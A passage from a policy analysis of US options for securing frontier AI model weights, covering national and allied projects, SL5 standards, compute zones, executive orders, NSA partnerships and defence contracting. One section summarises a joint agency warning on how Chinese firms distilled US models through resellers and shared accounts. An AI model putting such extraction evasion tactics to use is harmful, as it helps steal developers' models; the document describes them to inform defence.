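Nevo's programme would leave AI development with the companies. Harris and Harris describe how the United States could instead run a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. They spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. They favour building data centres on remote sites, staffing them with vetted contractors, and having an intelligence team protect them and disrupt rival projects abroad.

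Harris and Harris conclude that the Energy Department would probably have to own such a project, because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear materials. But most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the state could manage it day to day. They would therefore limit the department to general supervision and close monitoring of security, AI control and the chain of command. The labs would supply the technical expertise.

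They divide the costs more precisely than Nevo does. They note that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget, and conclude that the state could hardly fund a whole project. Private investors would continue to pay for making the AI more capable, in return for profits from models that the project judged safe to sell. The government would pay directly for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. This closely follows the externality argument, since the government would pay only for what private investors underfund. But the two kinds of spending are hard to separate in a single facility. A wall or a power supply serves both security and production, and investors would gain by classing as much spending as possible as security.

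Harris and Harris acknowledge several drawbacks. The project would be expensive, disruptive and politically difficult, and it would concentrate great power in a few hands. Its energy use would be too large to hide, so China would know about it from the start and try to sabotage it. Operations against Chinese projects could lead to escalation. Sharing profits among the investors in existing labs could let those companies shape the rules in their own favour. Congress would probably approve the money only after an alarming demonstration of AI's power, by which time it might be too late to build a secure project.

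Some of Harris and Harris's findings support a smaller role for the state. One former special forces operator told them that an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre, and the centre's head of security expected repairs to take at least six months. Preventing this would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which the owner of a $2 billion site should be willing to pay without a subsidy once told of the danger. They removed the technical details from their report for security reasons, so readers cannot check the figures.

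Belfield proposes a different project, led by the United States but shared with allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He models it on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allied countries paid different shares and received different levels of access. Governments and companies would first agree on a pilot and commit to buying the next generation of chips before it existed. They would then build a cluster in the United States and train a frontier model there, with American security agencies guarding the site. If the pilot worked, the partners would invest in larger clusters and gradually absorb other frontier projects by giving the partnership first claim on the best chips. Earlier generations of chips would go to licensed organisations.

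He compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, ranking each from first to third:

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are Belfield's judgements rather than measurements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate. Going by his table, anyone concerned only with theft would choose a national project, because each allied country admitted to a joint project adds another place where a spy could work. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British citizen who passed secrets from the wartime atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union.

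The case for including allies therefore has to rest on other benefits. Allies would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and they control parts of the chip supply chain that the United States cannot easily replace. Belfield also thinks that a joint project would alarm China less, because its members could not easily prepare a surprise attack in secret. But the partners would quarrel over decisions and access, and the F-35 programme, his model, is notorious for delays and overspending. Strict security would make it harder to recruit and keep researchers, and perhaps four competing projects would shrink to one.

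Both plans address a problem that Nevo's leaves unsolved: a foreign state can steal from whichever developer is least secure. A single project would remove the weaker targets, but it would also put everything in one place, where one theft or act of sabotage would do the most damage. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the United States should centralise development, but warns that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. Her proposed safeguards, including an expert board with binding authority and agreed thresholds at which work must stop, would address some of the fears about state control that such a project raises.

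Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, takes a position between Nevo's programme and a single project. He doubts that the country needs an effort on the scale of the atomic bomb project. He would reserve staff clearances and government-audited data centres for the most dangerous models. State secrecy would also cover the most sensitive assets of a middle tier, such as model weights, and most AI would remain unregulated. He describes the security spending as a joint investment by government and labs, but does not say how they would divide it. For the narrower purpose of protecting weights, a selective approach like his or Nevo's has a clear advantage because the government doesn't have to reorganise the whole industry before the first secure building opens.

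### What had started by October 2026

No funded federal programme to reach SL5 was publicly known by early October 2026. Related work may exist inside larger research budgets or classified ones, but no agency appeared to have adopted Nevo's programme or begun a government-owned SL5 data centre.

The most developed effort is the SL5 Task Force, which is not a state body but a project of a non-profit, the Institute for Security and Technology. It began in March 2025. By March 2026, it had a technical group of 100 people from labs, data centre operators and government, and a separate group of senior security figures. Contributors to its draft standard include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The target for having SL5 available is 2028 or 2029.

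The Task Force can write standards, build prototypes of individual measures and bring companies together, but it cannot afford a full-scale facility. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists proposals for research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA among the results the Task Force hopes for. It also says that, on the present course, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

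The government's visible contribution has been advice. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI data centre security. The agenda (NIST, 2026) included Thiergart on the SL5 standard and a RAND researcher on SL3. NIST also released a draft analysis of threats to AI data centres and gaps in their protection. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, the draft responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. RAND paid for its SL5 design from its own income and philanthropic gifts, without a government commission.

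Two other projects look similar but have different purposes. In one, the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run an AI cloud in data centres accredited for classified work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). It will serve American intelligence and defence users rather than protect the labs' own development work.

The Pentagon has also discussed lending about $5 billion to Fluidstack, a cloud company that works with Google and Anthropic. 凤凰网's *美国国防部拟向AI云计算公司Fluidstack提供50亿美元贷款，强化本土数据中心供应链* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says the loan would strengthen American supply chains and the manufacture of data centre components. This aim overlaps with Nevo's idea of investing in domestic production, and the proposed loan suggests the government is willing to consider sums of this size for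 AI infrastructure. But the loan was still under discussion in September 2026, and the summary mentions no requirement for Fluidstack to protect model weights in return.

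## Land, power and permits in exchange for security

A government can also reward security without spending money on it. Anyone building a large data centre needs land, electricity and permits, and the federal government controls part of the supply of each. It could provide them sooner to companies that agree to protect their models against foreign states.

Tim Fist proposes this exchange in *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, published by rebuilding.tech. Fist works at the Institute for Progress, the think tank that published Nevo's essay. An "AI infrastructure czar" appointed by the president would choose zones where companies could quickly build AI clusters (linked computers that can train a model together) of at least 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear power plants. The main candidates would be federal land, retired coal plants with grid connections, and places suited to nuclear,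 solar or geothermal power.

### What each side would give

Fist relies heavily on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for the sake of national defence. Companies in a zone would get three kinds of help:

- Equipment. The government could move their orders for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear to the front of suppliers' queues. Transformers take one to two years to arrive, and the largest turbine maker has reportedly sold all it can make until after 2030.
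- Finance. Federal loans would support new kinds of power plant, such as small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal, which struggle to raise money because their costs and schedules are uncertain.
- Permits. Agencies would use emergency and national security exemptions from environmental law, and would stop reviewing harmless early steps such as design work and buying materials.

In return, the companies would have to invest in protection against sophisticated attackers and coordinate this work with the government. Fist doesn't tie this requirement to one of RAND's security levels. In its advice on the White House's AI Action Plan, the Institute for Progress (2025) suggested starting from four existing standards: the Pentagon's CMMC Level 3 for contractors, FedRAMP High for cloud services, NIST's SP 800-171 for sensitive information and FIPS 140-3 for encryption. It conceded that these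 do not fully protect AI infrastructure against the most sophisticated attackers, and wanted agencies to help companies directly with the remaining gaps.

Fist proposes that eight agencies, including the NSA, the CIA and the FBI, write better specifications, screen staff and equipment, guard shipments and carry out test attacks. The government would therefore provide some of the security that the companies had promised. The test attacks might reveal that a company had broken its promise, but Fist does not say which agency would certify compliance or what the penalty would be for failing to comply.

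Fist accepts that a developer which spends enough on security to stop Chinese state hackers risks falling behind its rivals. The exchange he proposes would make up for the lost time. If a zone let the developer open a cluster a year sooner, and the security work took six months, it would still be six months ahead of where it would have been outside the zone. But this removes the disadvantage only if rivals cannot get the same privileges without the same duties.

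### The January 2025 order

President Biden had already put part of this idea into an executive order on 14 January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The departments of Defense and Energy were each to find at least three federal sites, if possible, and lease them to companies for frontier AI data centres. Construction was to start by January 2026, and the centres were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

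Bidders would have to submit a security plan, including who could enter the site, and the departments would weigh it along with 15 other criteria. The leases would require companies to follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security that cover everything developed, used or stored at the site, expressly including model weights. NIST and its AI Safety Institute would choose the standards in consultation with the two departments and the Director of National Intelligence.

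Companies would also have to report their investors and exclude any that the departments considered a security risk. They would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to study the dangers of models developed or run at the site. Those studies would not show whether a thief could copy the weights, and the January order did not assign anyone to inspect the security measures. The order also let the departments omit a lease term they judged inconsistent with their legal powers or the public interest.

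The companies would pay all the costs, including federal agencies' environmental reviews and the market value of the land. In return, they would get a site and a chance to get permits quickly. Fist thought this was too little. He objected that the order had no full plan for speeding up permits or relieving equipment shortages, and that it required clean energy even though gas turbines would have to supply much of the power at first. He also thought its security requirements were too weak to stop foreign states.

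### The July 2025 replacement

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order offers much of the speed and finance that Fist wanted. Qualifying projects can receive loans, grants, tax incentives or commitments to buy their output. They can also get quicker environmental reviews and access to federal land.

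It does not require projects to protect model weights. A project can qualify because it protects national security, but also because its sponsor has committed $500 million or because it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power. Leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations", which concern the base rather than the AI models.

In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House objected to the old order's diversity and climate requirements. Trump could have dropped those requirements and kept the security duties, but he revoked the whole order. This undermined the exchange on both private and federal land, because developers that could already get faster permits and federal finance had little reason to accept new duties in return.

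The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to work with industry to develop new technical standards for high-security data centres. But this passage is about data centres for military and intelligence use, and it doesn't make security a condition of permits for commercial ones.

### The federal sites offered since

In *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private development: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It has also leased land at a fifth, the former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio.

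The Oak Ridge tender, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025), lists "secure and scalable infrastructure" among its aims. It bars certain foreign-linked bidders and requires others to disclose their foreign connections. The department compares bids on the project, the plan for carrying it out, the return to the government, and the bidder's experience and finances. Security is not a separate criterion, though a project plan could cover it. One of the two areas on offer is just outside the fence of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and has no security rules of its own, so a tenant there would not get federal protection with the land.

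Building next to a national laboratory could add to the risk. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that each new partner or cloud connection gives attackers another way in. A foreign state trying to steal a company's model might also appear to be spying on nuclear systems, which could provoke a stronger response than it expected. These warnings apply more to shared networks than to neighbouring buildings, but Oak Ridge wants the new data centre to support some of the laboratory's own computing from as early as October 2028, so the two might also share networks.

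Portsmouth matters most for model weights, because OpenAI (2026) plans to train frontier models there. In August 2026, it announced a 20-year lease of about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity on private and federal land. It promised that the project would pay for its own power, limit its water use and create local jobs, and it pledged to publish annual reports. It made no commitment in the announcement about protecting weights.

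According to *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026), a company called Pike County Portsmouth DC has leased about 189 acres from the federal government. SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centre, and OpenAI will be its customer. A security clause in the federal lease might therefore bind only the leaseholder, unless each company passed the duty on to the next. The January order would have avoided this problem by covering any weights on the site, whoever owned them.

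There is no public sign that the Portsmouth lease includes any of that order's security conditions, although it may contain terms that neither side has announced. Federal negotiators were evidently able to ask for concessions in return for land, but the ones they are known to have obtained concern pollution, electricity prices and jobs. For example, the department's Office of Environmental Management says that the developer agreed to help pay for cleaning up the old plant.

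Two other agreements were unfinished in July 2026. The NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River, subject to "safety and security evaluations". The Department of Energy selected the investment company Brookfield to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, but Brookfield says the parties have to negotiate the final documents. The government could still add terms to both leases that require protection for model weights.

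### What a year's head start could pay for

The Energy Department put the cost of the Paducah project at more than $100 billion in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Suppose a similar data centre costs $100 billion and federal help lets it open a year sooner. The other figures here are invented. The centre makes a profit of $10 billion a year for ten years, after all costs except extra security. The extra security costs $7 billion over the centre's life, in today's money, and the company discounts future profits at 10% a year.

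The value of the extra year depends on what customers would otherwise have done. If they would have gone to a rival for good, the gain is that year's full profit of $10 billion. If they would have waited, the centre earns ten years of profit either way. Opening sooner adds $10 billion now but removes $10 billion ten years later. That later loss is worth about $3.9 billion today, so the gain is $6.1 billion.

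| Situation | Benefit to the company | Cost of security | Does it accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers would go to a rival | $10 billion | $7 billion | Yes |
| Customers would wait | $6.1 billion | $7 billion | No |
| Customers would wait, but security also saves the company $1.5 billion in expected theft losses | $7.6 billion | $7 billion | Yes |
| Customers would go to a rival, but security work delays opening by six months | $5 billion | $7 billion | No |
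| Customers would go to a rival, and security costs a third of the price of the centre | $10 billion | $33 billion | No |

The last row uses Ladish's guess that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget and applies it to a single building. To offset that cost, the government would have to bring the building's opening forward by more than three years. An earlier opening seems a plausible way to offset the cost of moderate security, but it could offset the cost of SL5 only if SL5 cost much less than Ladish guessed.

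Federal agencies also can't always speed up a project by a year. In June 2026, the Portsmouth campus entered FAST-41, a federal programme that coordinates permits and publishes a timetable for them. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains that the programme does not waive environmental laws or guarantee approval. After the first 800 megawatts, the campus will need new power plants and a transmission line of about 50 miles, and Ohio's regulators must approve both. If the campus is still waiting for turbines or the line, getting federal permits a year earlier won't speed it up. Fist's power to reorder suppliers' queues may therefore be more valuable to a developer than permits alone.

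### Who could avoid the bargain

A developer that already has private land, power and permits can refuse the exchange. Land gives the government less influence than permits do. For example, the project listed under FAST-41 at Portsmouth covers about 1,300 acres of private land next to the federal site, so a condition attached only to federal land would not apply to it. A condition attached to federal permits could apply, but it would not cover a project that needs only state approval.

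A company could also train a model in a secure zone and then run copies of it in less secure data centres elsewhere. Security duties that cover only one building would not protect those copies. A zone also would not protect a similar model belonging to a developer that stayed outside it. The exchange works best if most leading developers are short of electricity at the same time, because they would all have a reason to join.

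The government also has to set its terms early, because Harris and Harris reported that a finished data centre may be impossible to upgrade to SL5. Once a tenant has a long lease and a finished building, the government has little left to offer. At Portsmouth, construction will continue until 2032, and later phases may need further federal approvals, which would give the government another chance to ask for security.

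A faster permit can be worth as much as a grant without appearing in any budget. In the example, federal help is worth between $6.1 billion and $10 billion to the company, but Congress never votes on that sum. The help may also harm other people. If the government moves a data centre's turbines to the front of the queue, another buyer, perhaps a public utility, has to wait longer. If an agency skips an environmental review, nearby residents may face pollution that the review would have prevented.

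The January order limited this hidden subsidy by requiring companies to pay market rent and the cost of federal reviews, but this also gave them less reason to accept security duties. A government that wanted both security and transparency about the subsidy could publish an estimate of what the faster permits were worth, along with the security measures it got in return.

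## Protection in kind from intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies can help protect model weights without paying companies anything. They may know which developers a foreign service is targeting, and they have attack methods that no security firm can sell. But agencies have to spare scarce staff and risk exposing their own secrets, and companies have to reveal how their systems work and sometimes give details about their employees.

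| Help | What a company cannot buy | Cost to the state | What the company discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified warning | Knowledge of a foreign service's targets and methods | Analysts' time, and the risk of revealing how the agency knows | Enough about its network to match a warning to its systems, and the names of staff who need clearances |
| Test attacks | Secret software flaws of the kind states use | Skilled operators, and the risk of losing a flaw once the company has seen it | Access to working systems, and every weakness the testers find |
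| Vetting and counterintelligence | Government records on foreign agents and their contacts | Investigators' time | Employees' identities and roles, and often their finances and foreign ties |

RAND's attacker classes give a rough idea of what realistic test attacks would require. A standard operation by a leading state takes about 100 people for a year and up to $10 million. If American agencies tested five developers every quarter, the frequency Nevo proposes, and put that much effort into each test, they would need 2,000 people and up to $200 million a year. The actual requirements would be lower, because testers with the company's permission can skip months of reconnaissance and start with an insider's login. But no agency could routinely imitate a top-priority operation, which takes 1,000 people several years.

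Vetting is most useful if it continues after hiring. In October 2026, the Justice Department accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. The accusation is unproven, but if it is true, a background check before he joined might have found nothing, because the alleged spying came later. An agency could tell the company whether an employee has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer, which is information the company lacks.

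### The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act

Two bills would have the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American military and intelligence networks, write a guide to defending advanced AI. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* in the House in June 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young introduced the *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* in November (U.S. Congress, 2025). The two are companion bills (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*), but they differ in important ways.

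| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Product | An "AI Security Playbook" | Security guidance |
| Threats covered | Theft | Theft and sabotage |
| Role of government | Identify any security levels that need substantial government involvement, and describe a hypothetical project to build AI in a secure government environment | No such analysis |
| Classified material | An optional annex | An optional annex, and material for briefing "service providers" |
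| Reports to Congress | 90 and 270 days after the bill becomes law | 180 and 365 days after |

Both versions require the NSA to identify weaknesses specific to AI systems and the components that would help a thief most. It would also have to set out ways to detect attacks, respond to them and protect model weights. Its AI Security Center would do the work after interviewing experts, visiting AI facilities and reading the companies' safety policies. Both versions also require the NSA to work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to protect AI models from attacks by states, a description that fits RAND.

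The guide would cover any AI, private or public, whose theft the NSA's director considers a grave threat to national security. The bills give the example of a system that matches human experts at cyber offence or biological weapons. Developers would get the unclassified advice, and the public would get a version of the final report. The classified briefings in the Senate bill could be more useful, but the bill doesn't define the "service providers" who would receive them.

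Neither bill provides money for the companies or the NSA. Companies would not have to follow the guide or admit the agency to their buildings, and the NSA would not have to test a particular lab's defences. The House bill states that its analysis of government involvement does not authorise regulation or enforcement.

That analysis is still the most valuable part of either bill for deciding what the public should pay for. RAND's 2024 report did not specify what form government help with SL5 should take. The House version would require an agency with access to classified intelligence to identify where companies' own efforts stop being enough, but the Senate version drops that requirement.

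The House bill was still a proposal in January 2026, and the Senate bill was still one in February. Congress often puts the text of small bills into its annual defence and intelligence acts, so the duty could become law without either bill passing on its own.

### Services for willing companies

The president can order agencies to help without waiting for Congress. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The purpose is to secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include:

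- sharing threat intelligence and running test attacks together
- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research that companies cannot undertake alone
- better physical and cyber protection for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

Agencies would work directly with the companies, which goes well beyond a guide, and the memorandum covers most of the services in Nevo's programme. However, every item is optional and depends on money that Congress has provided or might provide later. A company that receives no help cannot sue. A later president could cancel the arrangement as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, which NSPM-11 replaced.

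The comparison with defence contractors refers to an existing NSA programme, which offers firms with Pentagon contracts free services that include blocking connections to known malicious websites, scanning their internet-facing systems for weaknesses and sharing threat intelligence. These services suit a supply chain with thousands of small firms, many of which have no security specialists. A frontier lab can buy website filtering and scanning, so it would benefit mainly from the intelligence. The number of firms enrolled would be weak evidence that the programme stops states from stealing secrets, because an enrolled firm can still lose them in an attack that nobody notices.

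Britain offers help on a similar model through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The NCSC's free Early Warning service tells organisations about signs of an attack on their networks. The service is easy to accept because organisations have to supply little more than their internet addresses and domain names. But the NCSC can only match warnings to the addresses it has, and it can't tell from those addresses whether a researcher has too much access to the weights. Protecting a lab against insiders would therefore require a much closer relationship.

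### What the government gets in return

Information also goes from the companies to the government. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which sets up a voluntary process for new models:

1. Agencies develop a classified way to measure how good a model is at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models".
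2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days for government access, and notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

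The classified assessment measures what a model could do to other people's computers, and a model could reach the threshold while its own weights have only SL2 defences. The government could still use the result to identify which weights most need guarding. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers, so a company might also learn that its model is more dangerous than it thought.

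Outsiders can't judge how well the process works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the framework by early August but has kept it confidential. Neither side has to publish the results or say which companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the review "productive".

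In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market. He was describing talks with developers under the June order. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* says the strategy is also meant to speed up the NSA's own acquisition of AI. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that he didn't name the companies involved. There is at least one exception to "all", because the White House had already left models with openly published weights out of the testing programme.

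The risk to a model's weights depends on the kind of access. The weights don't move if the NSA queries the model on the company's own servers, but running it in a government data centre creates a second copy that a spy could steal. The order calls for protection against hackers and insiders in such cases, and guarding secrets is part of the NSA's job, but Edward Snowden still took a large collection of its documents in 2013. A developer that wants help protecting its weights has good reason to offer access only through its own servers.

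### Warnings about distillation

The government has spoken publicly most about distillation, which copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation (AP, 2026). His memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence about these campaigns with American AI companies, according to The Next Web, and to exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable.

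Information sharing alone does little to deter a company abroad. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the day before the memorandum came out. The bill would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from a think tank, also calls for specific accountability measures and for rules that consider how access to advanced chips makes distillation possible.

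The NSA, the FBI and CISA followed in September with a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says they probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness. It also describes how the companies hid their requests behind resellers known as "transfer stations", spread them over several cloud providers and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

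The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious use, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They also advise subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which makes the copied data less useful. Finally, they recommend comparing information with other developers and cloud companies, because each company sees only part of a campaign spread over many providers.

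The advice is practical, and a small developer might learn a lot from it, but the leading labs probably knew much of it already. Anthropic had publicly accused three of the six Chinese companies in February, using evidence from its own accounts. The agencies mainly added the other three names and a judgement about what the Chinese government knew. AI developers still have to carry out all of the advice themselves.

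Readers also have to take much of the warning on trust. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The dates may be imprecise rather than the accusation false, but a company deciding whether to block customers would need more precise evidence, which the agencies may be able to share only with people who have security clearances.

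### Whether agencies have enough people

The specialists who could protect the labs also have other work. In 2026, Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, set up a task force with the NSA to put commercial AI models on top-secret networks. Most of the task force's technical expertise was to come from the NSA's AI Security Center, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. NSPM-11 makes the same center responsible for partnerships with the labs, and both bills would have it write the guide. An October press release from the NSA (2026) refers to a "Super Intelligence Security Center", which may be the center's new name.

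Civilian agencies outside the intelligence community have similar limits. The Commerce Department's CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations when it agreed in May to test unreleased models from Microsoft, Google and xAI. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, said it lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). She thought the agreements might help by giving CAISI more resources, in which case the companies would be subsidising the agency that tests their models.

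According to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), a newer White House task force on AI security also has problems with expertise and partnerships. CISA, which has the most experience sharing cyber threat information with ordinary businesses, has no visible role in it.

In-kind help still needs a budget. Unless Congress funds more staff for the agencies, each specialist sent to a lab leaves a military or intelligence network less protected, and Congress does not have to vote on whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

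### Whether companies will let spies in

The NSA wants to protect frontier models from foreign spies, judge how dangerous they are, and use them for intelligence work. Because it also breaks into foreign computers, it has a reason to remember any weakness it finds in a product used abroad. Foreign customers may trust a developer less if they know the NSA has examined its systems, and the developer can't easily prove that the agency looked only at its defences.

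Political disputes could further strain the relationship. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. A lab that relied on such an exception might stop receiving warnings because of a dispute over military use of its model, even though the danger of theft had not changed. In May, Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

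Judging by the public record, AI developers have so far cooperated with the government more than they have refused. According to CAISI, developers often give it versions of their models with some safety restrictions removed so that it can test them for national security risks. A company that does this for a civilian agency may still refuse to show the NSA its network or staff records. Companies might agree more readily if a civilian body managed the relationship and the NSA sent warnings and testers through it, under a written ban on using what they learn for spying. The company would have to trust the NSA to obey the ban, but if the NSA broke it, the company could try to enforce it or at least complain.

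### When free help changes a company's decision

A developer that receives free advice still does not bear the harm that a theft would do to others. In the earlier hypothetical example, the developer declined defences that cost $3 billion because they were worth only $1.5 billion to it. A guide to building them would change its decision only if the guide cut their cost by more than half.

A classified warning could have a larger effect. If a briefing convinced the developer that the chance of theft was 50% rather than 20%, and the defences still removed three-quarters of the risk, they would be worth $3.75 billion to it. The developer would buy the defences with its own money if it put the chance of theft above 40%. However, a developer that had overestimated the threat might cut its spending after seeing the intelligence.

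A briefing helps only if the developer believes it, and the developer can rarely check the evidence. If the agency also wants access to the developer's models, the developer may suspect it of exaggerating the danger. Specific warnings, such as the name of a compromised supplier or the address of a server already receiving stolen data, are more convincing because the developer can confirm them in its own records, but they are also the most likely to reveal how the agency got the information.

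## Defence contracts as an indirect source of security money

The Pentagon can pay for some of a developer's security when it buys AI for its own use. This requires no new subsidy programme, and the Pentagon already has contracts with several frontier developers. The level of protection depends on the type of contract and which copies of a model it covers.

### How a contract can pay for security

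The table uses the earlier invented example, in which a developer turned down defences that would cost $3 billion because they were worth only $1.5 billion to it.

| Route | What happens | Government's contribution to the $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Priced deliverable | The contract names a protected system, such as a model on an isolated network, and the government pays for it | Nothing, unless the contract covers the developer's main systems |
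| Overhead | The company charges the government a share of its general security costs | About $60 million, if 2% of the company's costs are for cost-reimbursed defence work |
| Profit | The company earns a profit and may spend some of it on security | Nothing guaranteed |

A priced deliverable is the easiest to check because the contract states what the government is buying and at what price. Overhead is harder to trace because it depends on federal accounting rules.

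Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays what the work cost the company and usually adds a fee. The company can also bill for part of its shared expenses if they are reasonable and the rules don't forbid them. The rules forbid billing for lobbying and alcohol but expressly allow it for guards and other protection of the company's premises. Company-wide network security normally counts as a shared expense too.

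The developer adds up its shared expenses and divides them among all its work, often in proportion to each job's direct cost. Suppose it has $20 billion of direct costs in a year, of which $400 million, or 2%, is for cost-reimbursed defence work. It also spends $3 billion on security that protects everything it does.

1. The security bill is 15% of direct costs, so each dollar of work carries another 15 cents for security.
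2. The defence work carries 15% of $400 million, which is $60 million.
3. The developer has to find the other $2.94 billion from its own funds or its other customers.

The same calculation works for any company:

government's contribution = security bill × (cost-reimbursed defence work ÷ all work)

The developer in the example needed slightly more than $1.5 billion before it would buy the defences. Cost-reimbursed defence work would therefore have to make up more than half of its business. That may be true of a specialist weapons manufacturer, but not of a company that sells mainly to businesses and the public.

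The example also overstates how quickly the company would recover the $3 billion by treating it as one year's expense. A company normally recovers the cost of a secure building through depreciation, spread over the building's life. It has to pay for the building upfront, and the government stops contributing if the contracts end.

### Why a fixed price reimburses nothing explicitly

Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays the agreed amount whatever the work costs the company. Suppose a developer agrees to do a job for $100 million and expects to spend $80 million on it. It then improves its security, which adds $12 million to the job's share of overhead. The government still pays $100 million, and the developer's profit falls from $20 million to $8 million.

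The developer could ask for $112 million next time, but a rival that hadn't spent the money on security could undercut it. If the government required the same security from every bidder, the developer would no longer have this disadvantage, and prices would probably rise to cover some of the cost.

When the government buys commercial AI services, it usually pays a market price, generally without examining the seller's costs, and nobody can tell how much of the price went on security. The Pentagon also buys new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. These may reimburse costs or pay fixed amounts, depending on what the two sides negotiate.

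Profit from a defence contract can still change a developer's decision if the developer must improve its security to win the contract. In the example, the developer would buy the defences if doing so won it contracts with more than $1.5 billion in profit. Contracts without that condition give a much weaker incentive, because the defences only reduce the chance that the developer will lose the business after a theft. Those contracts would have to add $10 billion to the developer's loss from a theft before it bought the defences. A government that wants its purchases to improve security therefore achieves far more by making security a condition of sale than by buying more.

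### The Pentagon's AI contracts

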